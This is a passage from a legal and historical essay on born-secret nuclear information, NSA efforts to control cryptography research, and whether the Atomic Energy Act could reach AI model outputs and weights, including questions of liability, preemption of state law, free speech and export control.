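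Donald Miller, one of Piel's partners at the magazine, suggested burning the 3,000 finished copies rather than shredding them, because somebody might piece shredded pages back together. The security officers agreed, and also had the proofs burned and the metal type melted down. A copy of the article with the Commission's deletions survives in the Commission's files in the National Archives.

*Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, says the editors told reporters that they had not considered any of the deleted material secret. Piel said that some of it had already been published elsewhere. If so, the Commission was less concerned about the facts than about Bethe stating them. He had headed the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos during the war, so readers would assume that he knew which published ideas were right.

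The Commission applied the same reasoning to its own staff. Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) describes an order that Commission scientists not discuss even the unclassified "technical aspects" of the bomb, because this might imply the Commission's approval. The Commission soon withdrew the wording of the order, but the order itself apparently remained. This reasoning makes a stronger case against Bethe's paragraphs than against Morland's article, because Bethe's authority came from his own work on the bomb, while much of Morland's came from the government's attempt to stop him.

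Piel complied, but he gave the story to the *New York Times*, which put it on the front page on April 1. He feared that someone at the Commission would leak the affair to Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was then accusing many Americans of disloyalty, and that the magazine would not survive it. According to another article in *Scientific American*, he told the *Times* that under strict compliance with the Commission's policies "we could not teach physics". He also threatened to take any further censorship to the Supreme Court, but never had to. The deletions held because Piel accepted them and because Bethe, as a consultant to the Commission, was in no position to publish the full text elsewhere. In 1979 neither *The Progressive* nor Hansen had any such obligation to the government.

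The National Coalition Against Censorship's *Banning the Bomb, Then and Now* (2015) compared the 1950 burning with a new dispute, evidently the one over Kenneth Ford's history of the hydrogen bomb, and noted that officials made no comparable legal threats this time. Ford could still have learned from their requests for changes which passages they thought sensitive.

### Prosecutions for communicating Restricted Data

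After it dropped the *Progressive* case, the Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry. Newspapers reported that officials suspected government scientists, including some at Argonne, of leaking secrets to the people who wrote the hydrogen bomb stories. One source claimed that Hansen's letter resembled parts of the government's secret briefs. DeVolpi and Marsh, who had the clearances to compare them, found no resemblance. In September 1980 the department announced that it would not prosecute anyone for violating the Atomic Energy Act or the court orders. The decision covered the students who had defied an order and the newspapers that had printed Hansen's letter while it was still classified.

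Later prosecutions have involved people with official access to the data. In September 2010 a grand jury indicted Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos from 1979 to 1988, and his wife Marjorie, a former technical writer and editor there, on charges of communicating Restricted Data to help a foreign nation. Both had held clearances for such data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The department's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Worker Sentenced for Violating Atomic Energy Act* (2014) reports that Marjorie Mascheroni pleaded guilty and received a year and a day in prison. Her husband had passed nuclear weapons data to a man he took for a Venezuelan official. He received five years, according to the department's *U.S. Sentencing Memorandum as to P.L. Mascheroni, January 12, 2015* (2015).

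Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer from Maryland, and his wife Diana pleaded guilty in August 2022 to conspiring to communicate Restricted Data on the design of nuclear-powered warships. He was sentenced to more than 19 years and she to more than 21, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*. The offense that requires only "reason to believe" carries at most ten years, so both must have been convicted of the more serious one, which requires intent. The case concerned the part of the definition that covers the use of nuclear material to produce energy, and did not involve bombs.

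It is hard to establish how often prosecutors have used the Espionage Act instead. The two laws overlap because a stolen weapon design is both Restricted Data and information about national defense, so a prosecutor can charge under either law or both. The most famous atomic spies, Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, were tried under the Espionage Act because their spying came before the 1946 Act. Cases that never reach court are even harder to count. American criminal trials are public, so prosecutors sometimes drop charges rather than reveal the secrets they would need as evidence. The government declassified some atomic information to convict the Rosenbergs, and officials later considered declassifying much more because of what the trial had made public.

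Nobody seems to have been convicted under either law for deriving restricted data independently. This may be partly because few people publish such work. A prosecutor would also have to prove what the author intended or had reason to expect, and persuade a jury, in public, that the data were genuine. Neither is hard to prove against an insider who sells documents to a foreign agent, because the documents are official and the sale is good evidence of intent.

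### Whether the publication did harm

There is no public evidence that any country used Morland's article or Hansen's letter to build a hydrogen bomb. Experts dispute whether any country has developed one since 1979. Even if one clearly had, that would not show that its designers learned anything from the magazine, because they might have worked out the design themselves or obtained it from spies.

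The lack of evidence that the article helped any weapons program is only mildly reassuring, because a government that saved six months by using it would have no reason to admit it and might not even know. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that the success of the born secret rule "may be indirect", and notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicized reports of a terrorist group with one. However, treaties, the cost of producing the material and the protection of alliances could explain the same facts. The articles of 1979 were a small test of the rule. The information came out, and the wave of new hydrogen bombs that Warren's witnesses feared did not follow. This counts against the more alarming predictions, but the articles may still have helped a program that was already under way.

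The Los Alamos reports are a more serious concern than the article. They were official and more detailed, and at least one had been open to the public for almost four years. A foreign agent who found it would have had little use for Morland's article, and the library has no record of who read the report.

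## The attempt to control private cryptography research

The article that Warren banned described a weapon with no civilian use. In the same years the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own, was trying to control private research on cryptography, the science of codes and ciphers. Banks, companies and ordinary computer users also needed this research.

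### Why public research alarmed the agency

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious cryptography in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a paper on what became public-key cryptography. In older systems, the sender and receiver share a secret key, which someone must first deliver safely. A public-key system has two related keys, one for encrypting a message and another for decrypting it. The House Committee on Government Operations compared this to a mailbox with two combinations, one that anyone may know for putting letters in and one that only the owner knows for taking them out. People who have never met can therefore write to each other in secret.

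The NSA read foreign governments' messages, and it worried that published research might show those governments that their systems were weak or help them build stronger ones. It also worried that private researchers might publish methods like those that protected American communications, and that foreign codebreakers could then study those methods.

The NSA began by claiming powers it did not have. In June 1975 a researcher who worked with the agency told the National Science Foundation, which funds much university research, that only the NSA could legally pay for work on cryptography. Fred Weingarten, the official in charge of the grants, held up new ones until the foundation's lawyers reported that they could find no such law. Two NSA officials visited him in April 1977 and suggested that a presidential directive gave them control. When he told them what the lawyers had found, they said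 they would have to get a law passed. Weingarten agreed to send them grant proposals for technical comment, but he would not accept secret reviews of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why."

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The NSA did have some power over inventors under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Patent Office examiners check every application against the defense agencies' lists of sensitive subjects and show the agencies any that match. If an agency head believes disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it without limit. In 1980 an inventor who disobeyed faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

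In fiscal 1979 the office received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Only 43 of the orders covered applications not already marked classified, so most applied to inventions by the government or its contractors.

The Act is narrower than the born secret rule. An invention is unrestricted until an official orders it kept secret, and the law applies only to people who seek a patent. The Act also provides for compensation because, as the court explained in *Halpern v. United States* (1958), an inventor under a secrecy order cannot profit from the work. But the Defense Department had received only 29 claims for compensation since 1945, while the armed services' patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders since 1940. One inventor, David Pelton Moore, told the House subcommittee that a 1956 order had ended the United Mine Workers' interest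 in financing his rubber-based explosive.

Some secrecy orders last for decades. *Invention Secrecy Orders Reach a 20 Year High* (Steven Aftergood, 2014) describes a device to counter radar jamming whose inventor applied for a patent in 1977 and received it in 2014. In September 2014, 5,520 secrecy orders were in effect.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on April 21, 1978. He had invented a cipher device, partly with a National Science Foundation grant, and the university's research foundation had applied for the patent. The order did not explain the danger or how to appeal. It required him to name the people he had sent his technical report to, but the department secretary might have mailed it to anyone who asked. He worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked his own work. The university's chancellor protested,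 newspapers covered the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June.

Around the same time, the NSA obtained an order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios that Carl Nicolai and his partners had invented. Nicolai accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office withdrew this order in October.

Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become the NSA's director in 1977, called the Davida order a mistake by a middle-level employee, since the material was already in the open literature. He defended the Nicolai order. He told the journal *Science* that his reviewers had disagreed about the telephone scrambler, and that when in doubt "we should err on the side of national security." This is close to Warren's reasoning about the disparity of risk. Inman also complained that the inventors were using the order as advertising, because customers would assume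 that a device the NSA wanted to restrict must be good. The Department of Energy's objections to hydrogen bomb articles had a similar effect.

Inman said that if Davida had published in an academic journal instead of applying for a patent, nobody would have considered a secrecy order. The law therefore gave inventors a reason to publish first, which was the opposite of what the NSA wanted. Inman later required a board of senior staff to approve each request for an order. By March 1980 the agency had only seven orders left, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

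### Export rules and scientific conferences

Export law seemed to reach further, because it covered information that nobody wanted to patent. Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) begins its history with a 1977 symposium of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, where researchers were to present several important papers on cryptography. That July, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the institute that scientists who discussed such research could face prosecution under the export laws. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later found that Meyer, a member of the institute, had written on his own initiative. Hellman's group still presented its work at Cornell University that October.

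Meyer's reading of the law had some basis. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations required a State Department license to export cryptographic devices and other listed munitions, or technical data about them. Disclosing such data to a foreigner counted as an export, even at a symposium in the United States. Published data were exempt, but a footnote made authors responsible for obtaining any government approval they needed to publish. An author could therefore break the rules by publishing without that approval, even though the data would be exempt once published.

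In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the regulations were unconstitutional to the extent that they imposed a prior restraint on privately developed cryptographic ideas. The lawyers thought the Atomic Energy Act was "perhaps the closest analogy," but they found no sign that anyone had challenged its controls in court on First Amendment grounds. They thought review before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards.

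The department did not publish this opinion, and the House subcommittee released it in February 1980. Inman said he disagreed with it and that it did not bind his agency. He preferred a 1978 appeals court decision, *United States v. Edler Industries*, which had upheld the regulations in a case about rocket and missile components. But the court had upheld them by reading them narrowly, as covering data significantly related to specific items on the munitions list. The Justice Department's lawyers replied that blueprints for military equipment were different from cryptographic ideas.

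The State Department tried to reassure scientists the same month. It announced that the regulations did not require review before publication and did not cover basic theory, but did cover algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application." An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, so a new encryption algorithm can be both mathematics and a practical tool. Congress had abandoned a similar distinction between science and technique in 1946, when it created Restricted Data.

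### From a proposed law to voluntary review

Inman wanted clearer authority. In October 1978 he gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director, and the journal reported that he would like powers similar to those the Atomic Energy Commission had held. In a speech the following January he described restrictions much milder than the born secret rule. They would apply only to a core of critical information, the government would have to prove its case and get a court's approval, and anyone who lost money would receive prompt compensation.

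According to The Encryption Compendium, the NSA failed to get legislation because such a law would have conflicted with the aims of Congress and the Carter administration. The agency turned to the universities instead. The American Council on Education, an association of colleges, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel, along with representatives of the main computing and mathematics societies.

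The NSA's lawyer asked the members to accept on faith that public cryptography might sometimes endanger the country, because he could not show them the evidence. In May they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint, without deciding whether to recommend it. By October a subcommittee had drafted a largely voluntary plan. Authors and publishers would send certain papers to the NSA before publication. If they and the agency's staff could not agree, five advisers with security clearances would recommend whether the government should try to stop the paper. The NSA's director would choose two of the advisers and the President's science adviser would choose three.

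In 1981 the group recommended voluntary review, with only one member disagreeing, according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*. Researchers had submitted 25 papers by 1982, "without mishap." This shows that some researchers were willing to cooperate, but not that the review protected any secrets, since anyone who expected an objection did not have to submit a paper.

Scientists also cooperated under some pressure. The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982) reported that Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, had twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practice it themselves. The NSA had already kept some work out of print through informal requests. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House subcommittee that the agency had caused authors to withhold three articles. One was his own study of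 how Polish codebreakers solved a German cipher machine before World War II. He said he was willing to withhold it, "but I wanted a decent reason."

### What the House committee found

The first two parts of the 1980 report, unlike the part on Restricted Data, contain findings and recommendations. In the first part, on patents, the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that wars had shaped invention secrecy and that Congress had never worked out a peacetime rationale for it. No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, and the right to compensation was "more illusory than real." The law favored defense contractors over independent inventors, who had to choose between publishing without a patent and risking government control of their ideas.

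In the second part, on cryptography, the committee found no law, policy or regulation to support the NSA's claims over private research, and "no shred of evidence" that private cryptographic ideas were born classified. It thought efforts to restrict these ideas raised enormous constitutional questions. But it warned that if Congress waited, such ideas might become "born secret" through regulations or agreements.

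In August 1980, the National Science Foundation told the computer scientist Leonard Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman called him the next day to say the NSA wanted to pay for the work. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency might classify his results or cut off his funding if he objected. The committee urged the foundation to keep the NSA's security concerns out of its cryptography grants and asked the State Department to rewrite the export rules.

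The members were also skeptical of secret evidence. Inman had testified that none of the private cryptographers' ideas were new to the government, a claim outsiders could not check. The report describes an episode from the 1971 Pentagon Papers litigation. The government brought a judge its most sensitive example, a decoded North Vietnamese message, inside several envelopes in a locked briefcase from the NSA's director. A *Washington Post* reporter found the same message in a book of published Senate hearings he had with him.

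This is a good reason to test secret claims, but it does not prove Inman wrong. In 1997 the British government revealed that its cryptographers had discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s.

### The Bernstein rulings

The export rules were still in force in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the human-readable source code of his encryption program, Snuffle, and a paper about it. The government required an export license, and he sued.

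In 1996 a federal trial judge in California ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A three-judge appeals panel upheld her decision on encryption source code in 1999, by two votes to one. The majority objected mainly that the rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked safeguards such as firm deadlines and prompt court review. The ruling did not cover object code, the form that a computer runs. It also left room for a licensing system with better procedures, much as the Justice Department's lawyers had in 1978.

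The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended without another appellate decision. Mark and Scher are right that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, although they attribute this to the government's withdrawal of the case before it could reach the Supreme Court. The withdrawn opinion has no binding force, and the trial judge's rulings settled the matter only between Bernstein and the government. Other judges may follow her reasoning but need not.

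### How encryption differed from bomb design

Civilian demand was the most obvious difference. A report for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, listed electronic payments, trade secrets and confidential records among the uses that needed ever better encryption. It recommended that the government weigh these benefits when considering restrictions on research. The market was still tiny, with licensed exports of cryptographic devices worth only $1.8 million in fiscal 1979, so the argument depended on a forecast that demand would grow, which proved correct.

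Restricted Data on reactors and enrichment also had civilian uses, but only a few companies used it, and they needed government licenses anyway, whereas anyone with a computer might need encryption. Hellman argued that weak encryption could even harm national security, because the United States was the most computerized country and had the most to lose from eavesdroppers. He cited an estimate that the NSA could read only 4 percent of the messages it intercepted. If the estimate was right, the agency was asking the public to accept weaker protection for a small and shrinking benefit, though a few important messages could be very valuable.

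The government had a head start in both fields, but its lead was much more secure in bomb design. The Manhattan Project and its successors produced most of the knowledge about nuclear weapons, so the born secret rule mainly protected the government's own work. The NSA could also point to old inventions, including two by the cryptologist William Friedman that were so secret that nobody had applied for patents. IBM engineers designing a standard cipher for civilian use found that they had unknowingly used classified principles, which the NSA asked them not to reveal. But such cases also show that outsiders were catching up. Inman himself thought they might match the government's existing work within a decade.

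Encryption also needed no scarce material like plutonium, which governments can guard even after a bomb design is public. Davida testified that there was often little difference between theory and application in computer science, and that cheap microprocessors could turn "almost abstract ideas into machines overnight." With no scarce material to guard, the NSA had a stronger motive to control publication, but control was also harder. Export licenses could slow the sale of finished machines, but they could do little to stop a foreign programmer from using a published algorithm on an ordinary computer.

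## Whether the Atomic Energy Act covers AI outputs and model weights

A language model can generate a description of a nuclear weapon that no one at the company that built the model has read. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson argue in their essay on AI and the born secret rule that the Atomic Energy Act may already restrict such a description, and sometimes the model's weights too.

Zhang and Henderson base their argument on two features of the law. The born secret reading applies regardless of who produced the information, so it should also cover information produced by a machine. And in 1979 Judge Warren banned Morland's article partly because it brought certain concepts together for the first time, and language models routinely combine scattered sources. Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb "may well be communicating restricted data", and they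 see "a high chance" of liability even if every source was public.

That estimate seems too high. The government would have to prove several elements, and some are much harder than others to prove against an AI developer.

### Whether an answer is Restricted Data

The definition of Restricted Data easily fits an AI answer, because it covers "all data" on its three subjects. It therefore includes even an incorrect bomb design, which matters because language models often make confident mistakes.

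The main limit on the Act's coverage is declassification. Officials keep reviewing which restricted data they can release under 42 U.S.C. § 2162, so what the Act covers changes over time. A developer can look up what the government has published but has no list of what remains secret.

Department of Energy regulations give private parties some protection. The current rule, *§ 1045.90* of the Code of Federal Regulations, still requires a written decision by the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary, which was the main safeguard in 1998, but the public notice need not give any details. A companion provision refers to information generated "by persons in the United States", which leaves the position of a foreign developer or user unclear.

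Two officials cannot rule on a popular model's answers one at a time, but they could classify a topic or the weights of a particular model, much as the Secretary classified parts of the SILEX process. Until they do, the department's rules count against treating an AI answer as classified, although on the strict born secret reading the answer is restricted even without such a decision.

### Whether weights are Restricted Data

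Section 2274 of the U.S. Code covers "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data". If a model reliably gives a bomb design in reply to a simple question, its weights arguably incorporate that design even though nobody can read it in them, much as an encrypted file incorporates a text. The section also mentions any "model", but it lists the word with sketches, photographs and instruments, so the word most naturally means a physical model.

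Zhang and Henderson suggest that weights may be born secret as soon as training encodes the information in them, if the public can retrieve it. They add that this might apply only to the weights "attributable to the nuclear information". Nobody can yet identify those weights reliably. The word "incorporating" also suggests that the whole file would count, just as a whole report does if one page contains a secret.

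A model that has memorized a design differs from one that could work it out. If the training data included a secret document and the model repeats it when asked, the weights incorporate the document in a fairly ordinary sense. A model that could derive the design only after days of calculation is more like a competent physicist. Livermore's three recruits had the ability to design a bomb before they did so, but the secret was not in their heads until they worked it out. If the ability to derive a secret were enough to make a model restricted, every sufficiently capable model would be restricted, whatever its training data contained.

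Zhang and Henderson also distinguish between hosted and open-weight models. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can filter the answers, so they think perhaps only the outputs are born secret. Filtering is extremely difficult once other people run the model themselves, so the weights of an open-weight model might be born secret too.

This makes sense as an account of risk but is doubtful as law. The definition of Restricted Data depends on the subject of the information, regardless of how well it is guarded, so a bomb design in a locked safe is still Restricted Data. Likewise, if a model's weights incorporate a secret, that is true even on the developer's own server. Hosting a model and releasing its weights differ in what the developer communicates. The developer of a hosted model sends out answers, while the publisher of an open-weight model sends out the weights, along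 with everything that anyone can later get from them.

*Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, objects to dividing AI into "open" and "closed". It describes a system as a set of components, such as weights, training data and source code, each of which can be more or less open. A developer might, for example, give its weights to only ten research partners. Section 2274 has no minimum audience, so giving the weights to even one partner would count as communication, though few people would call the model open-weight.

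### Who communicates the answer

Section 2274 applies to "whoever" has possession of, access to or control over the information and passes it to "any individual or person". A model is not a person whom a court can fine or imprison, so the government would have to show that somebody else communicated the answer.

The developer of a hosted model is the most likely defendant, because it controls the model and the answer is on its computers before reaching the user. But although the developer's system composes the text, no employee chooses or sees the words. The developer therefore falls between a telephone company, which carries secrets it did not compose, and a magazine, which publishes articles its editors have read. A court would have to decide whether operating such a system amounts to communicating whatever it writes.

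The host is often a different company from the developer. If a start-up runs someone else's open-weight model for its customers, the start-up sends the answers. The developer has communicated only the weights, perhaps a year earlier, in a public release.

Users face less legal risk. Section 2275 makes it a crime to receive Restricted Data only with intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation, although Zhang and Henderson write as if "reason to believe" were also enough. A curious user who stumbles on a restricted answer has therefore committed no offense. Someone who asks for a bomb design on behalf of a foreign government may have committed one even if the model refuses, because the section also covers attempts. A user who runs an open-weight model privately has only generated the data, which the Act does not forbid. If she then sends the answer to a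 friend, she is in the same legal position as the engineer with the note on a bomb.

Some developers may also fall under section 2277, which covers people in positions of trust and does not require proof that they expected harm. Under the U.S. Code, it applies to contractors of any federal agency, so it might cover a company that sells its model to an agency whose work is unrelated to nuclear weapons. But the contractor must "knowingly" communicate the data, which is hard to prove when nobody at the company has seen the model's answer.

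### What counts as reason to believe

In applying the "reason to believe" requirement of section 2274, Warren inferred the editors' state of mind from the content of the article. Zhang and Henderson apply the same reasoning to AI developers. If the government can show that a model combined sensitive concepts for the first time, they think it is "not a far stretch" to claim that the developer had reason to believe the answer could do harm.

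They think developers' public warnings would help the government. The AI company Anthropic had warned of real risks within two or three years from frontier models, the most capable ones, involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In October 2024 it said it believed the industry was now "substantially closer" to those risks.

A warning like this is weak evidence of what a developer knew about any particular answer. It covers cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon, so its author might have been thinking mainly of biology. It concerns future capabilities and names no country that would use them. The statute refers to "such data", meaning the data the defendant communicated, and to what "will" happen rather than what might. Treating general warnings as proof of knowledge would also reward developers who never test their models or don't disclose the results.

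More specific evidence would be much stronger. For example, a developer might release a model after its own tests produced a detailed design that experts recognized as dangerous, or keep serving an account after learning that it belonged to a foreign weapons laboratory. Officials could also warn the developer, as they warned *The Progressive* before the lawsuit. A popular model's having users abroad is not enough. *The Progressive* could have had foreign readers too, and foreigners' use of a product does not show that a foreign government will use a particular answer.

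### What an injunction could order

Under section 2271 of the U.S. Code, only the Attorney General can bring an action for a violation of the Act, so a competitor, an injured person or a state official cannot use the Act to sue a developer. Zhang and Henderson add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs.

An injunction would be easier to obtain than a conviction, because section 2280 also covers violations that are about to happen. Even if the developer knew nothing about the earlier answers, a government suit describing them would make it hard for the developer to claim ignorance of later ones.

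Under 42 U.S.C. § 2280, a court may grant an injunction, a restraining order "or other order", including one to enforce compliance. It could order the developer of a hosted model to block a subject or suspend the service until the developer has a better filter. Such an order would be difficult to draft because the model's future answers do not exist yet, so officials could not mark passages in them as they could in the finished manuscript in 1979. An order to withhold "all Restricted Data" would be too vague for a developer that does not know what the term covers. A precise order would contain the secrets it protected, so the court would have to seal it and the engineers who carried it out would need clearances.

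A court could forbid a developer to publish a model's weights. Once the weights were published, the court could order the developer to take down its own copy, but that order would not bind others who already had copies, just as the 1979 injunction did not bind Charles Hansen. A developer abroad might be beyond the court's reach.

### Three possible answers

Suppose a student asks why uranium 235 sustains a chain reaction and natural uranium on its own does not make a bomb. The answer is not Restricted Data because the government declassified it long ago, not because it appears in textbooks. A court therefore has nothing to prohibit, regardless of who gives the answer or why the student asked.

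Suppose a user asks a hosted model to collect what the open literature says about one aspect of weapon design and explain how the facts fit together. Each fact is public, but no publication contains the whole account. Under Warren's reasoning, the compilation may be Restricted Data. The department refused to release even the list of unclassified works that the Livermore physicists used, which suggests that officials would agree. The developer probably communicates the compilation, but without a warning or a revealing test result, it has little reason to expect a particular harm. A prosecution would therefore probably fail, but a court could still enjoin further answers of the same kind. If the user instead gathers public facts and writes the account herself, the developer has sent her nothing restricted.

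The third answer comes from a research agent, an AI system that works through many steps with little supervision and uses tools such as calculation software. Zhang and Henderson single out agents that could reconstruct nuclear secrets in this way. For example, an energy company might set an agent to work on laser fusion, and after a week it might derive a result that is new to the open literature and useful for a hydrogen bomb. KMS Fusion was in much the same position in 1969. On the born secret reading, the result would be Restricted Data as soon as the agent saved it to a file, possibly days before anyone opened the file.

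The case for restriction is strongest here, since the rule was meant to control important discoveries before officials had heard of them. But punishment may be harder to justify than in the other two cases, because the developer does not know what the agent found and the energy company may not recognize its military use. If a weapons expert explains that use to them, anyone who then shares the result runs a much greater risk of punishment.

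### No ruling and no guidance

No court has decided whether any of this is correct, and Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the 1979 ruling is not binding. Their argument also depends on reading the Act broadly enough to cover private work. A judge who shared Mary Cheh's constitutional doubts would want clearer words from Congress before applying the Act to a magazine article, let alone to text that no human wrote. But the Act could still apply to language models, even though Congress had never heard of them in 1954, because courts regularly apply old statutes to new technology when the words fit.

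Prosecutors may never ask a court to decide whether the Act covers AI outputs or model weights. Mark and Scher point out that even clear breaches of the Act often lead to charges under espionage law instead. They cite Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to an Israeli contact. The documents included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage. In a trial over an AI answer, the government would also have to present evidence that the answer was dangerous, and so risk confirming that it was accurate.

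The Department of Energy does not seem to have issued any public guidance on when a model's answer or weights become Restricted Data. Its policy *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (December 29, 2025) concerns the department's own adoption of AI. The policy describes a model's output as "derived synthetic content", which is a fair description of a compilation but does not settle the output's legal status.

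Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for restricted information. A few large companies may be able to raise the matter with officials privately, but smaller ones have no obvious way to do so. Zhang and Henderson consider guidance especially urgent for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. They have some doubts about this remedy, though. If ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, they write, policy should perhaps focus on "downstream interventions" instead of on information. One such intervention would be guarding uranium and plutonium.

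### What follows for state AI laws

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. It would have made developers liable for critical harms, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Critics argued that national security is a federal matter. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may support these critics, because the Act "does not contain a savings clause", so the federal government may have exclusive authority over nuclear information.

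Federal law can displace state law when Congress expressly says so, when the two laws conflict, or when federal regulation fills a field so completely that it leaves no room for the states. Lawyers call the last of these field preemption. A savings clause, which leaves other laws in force, makes field preemption harder to argue.

The Act contains several clauses that preserve state authority. The best known, section 2021(k) of the U.S. Code, preserves the power of states "to regulate activities for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". It begins with the words "Nothing in this section", and section 2021 divides the regulation of nuclear materials between the federal government and the states. Subsection (k) therefore prevents anyone from using that division to displace other state laws, but it does not mention the Restricted Data provisions, so it does not settle the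 matter in California's favor. Section 2023 has a similar disclaimer, which applies only to that section's rules on low-level radioactive waste.

Section 2279 is more relevant, and Zhang and Henderson overlook it. It provides that sections 2274 to 2278b, which include all the Restricted Data offenses, "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". Congress may have been thinking mainly of the Espionage Act, but the provision is not limited to federal laws, so a state could reasonably cite it against the claim that these offenses leave no room for state law.

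The federal government could also cite Section 2021(m), which provides that no agreement with a state affects the federal power to issue rules to protect Restricted Data. This shows that Congress wanted to keep that power, though not that it wanted to exclude every state law on the subject. The government could also point out that a savings clause does not protect a state law that directly conflicts with a federal one.

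The leading cases help little because they concern power plants. *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (Heflin 2023), a report for Congress, explains that states may not regulate the radiological safety of nuclear power but keep their authority over need, reliability, cost and related concerns. According to *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a legal commentary, the history of section 2021(k) shows that Congress deliberately left the extent of preemption undefined outside radiation hazards. A court would have to decide whether an AI law is about radiation at all. A rule against helping people build bombs seems to have a different purpose from a rule about reactor leaks.

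Some state laws would therefore be more vulnerable than others. A law that made it illegal for a model to disclose nuclear weapons information, and let state officials define that information, would be especially vulnerable, because only the federal government can declassify Restricted Data and state officials generally do not know what is secret. A law that made developers publish detailed results from testing their models' nuclear knowledge might force them to break federal law. But general duties to test models, report accidents or pay damages after a disaster do not require a state to decide what is secret. SB 1047's liability rule was mostly of this kind.

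The Act also does not cover chemical or biological weapons, so a successful challenge to the nuclear part of a state law should leave the rest in force. SB 1047 was vetoed, as Nobel and colleagues note, so no court had to consider it. Congress could settle the matter by expressly preempting state laws. A 2025 budget bill at first contained a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which would have made the argument about savings clauses unnecessary.

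### Whether AI outputs are protected speech

If the First Amendment protects a model's answers, a court order blocking them is a prior restraint, and the government has to meet something like Justice Stewart's test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The government has to show much less if the answers are unprotected.

The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court protected corporate spending on political speech, reasoning that corporations are associations of citizens, who have rights of their own. Salib argues, in a point that Mark and Scher take up, that this reasoning does not extend to language models because they are not made up of people.

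Eugene Volokh, another legal scholar, focuses on the listener's interests instead. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, although the foreigners who wrote it may have no rights under the Constitution. The writings of dead people are protected for the same reason. On this view, a reader's interest in an answer is enough to protect it, whether or not the model counts as a speaker.

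Mark and Scher doubt that courts will recognize a model as a speaker with its own rights, but they expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to produce, as an amplified form of that person's speech. They think speech requires a human intention as well as an audience, since a falling tree does not speak just because someone hears it. In their view, the user supplies that intention, even if the model distorts what she meant.

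This argument works well for a user who asks for help with a pamphlet, but less well for one who asks a question because she does not know the answer. She could not have expressed the bomb design she receives. Volokh's argument is a better basis for protecting answers to questions, because she wants to learn something, as a magazine reader does. Protection would not necessarily defeat the government, since Warren banned Morland's article even though it was undoubtedly speech.

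Mark and Scher compare model weights to object code, because weights instruct a machine and people do not discuss them number by number. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training a model, which engineers write and read, but not the weights. They compare this to architecture, where a building's plans express ideas but the city can still regulate its fire exits.

Zhang and Henderson cite *Bernstein*, the encryption case, for the claim that object code falls outside the First Amendment, but this goes too far because the withdrawn appeals opinion left the status of object code undecided. Other appeals courts have held that code can be both functional and expressive. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study them, which gives the files some value as communication. Still, a court would probably find it easier to stop a developer from publishing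 weights than to forbid an answer in English. If so, the government would have the most freedom to act on open-weight models, where they also see the greatest danger.

### Export controls on single answers

Export law may restrict far more AI answers than the Atomic Energy Act does. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data for the design, production or operation of military equipment. The Export Administration Regulations cover technology for civilian goods that also have military uses. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a 2025 article in the online law and national security journal Just Security, applies both sets of regulations to individual AI answers. Both depend on what the information is for, so a missile schematic can be controlled whether an engineer or a model produced it.

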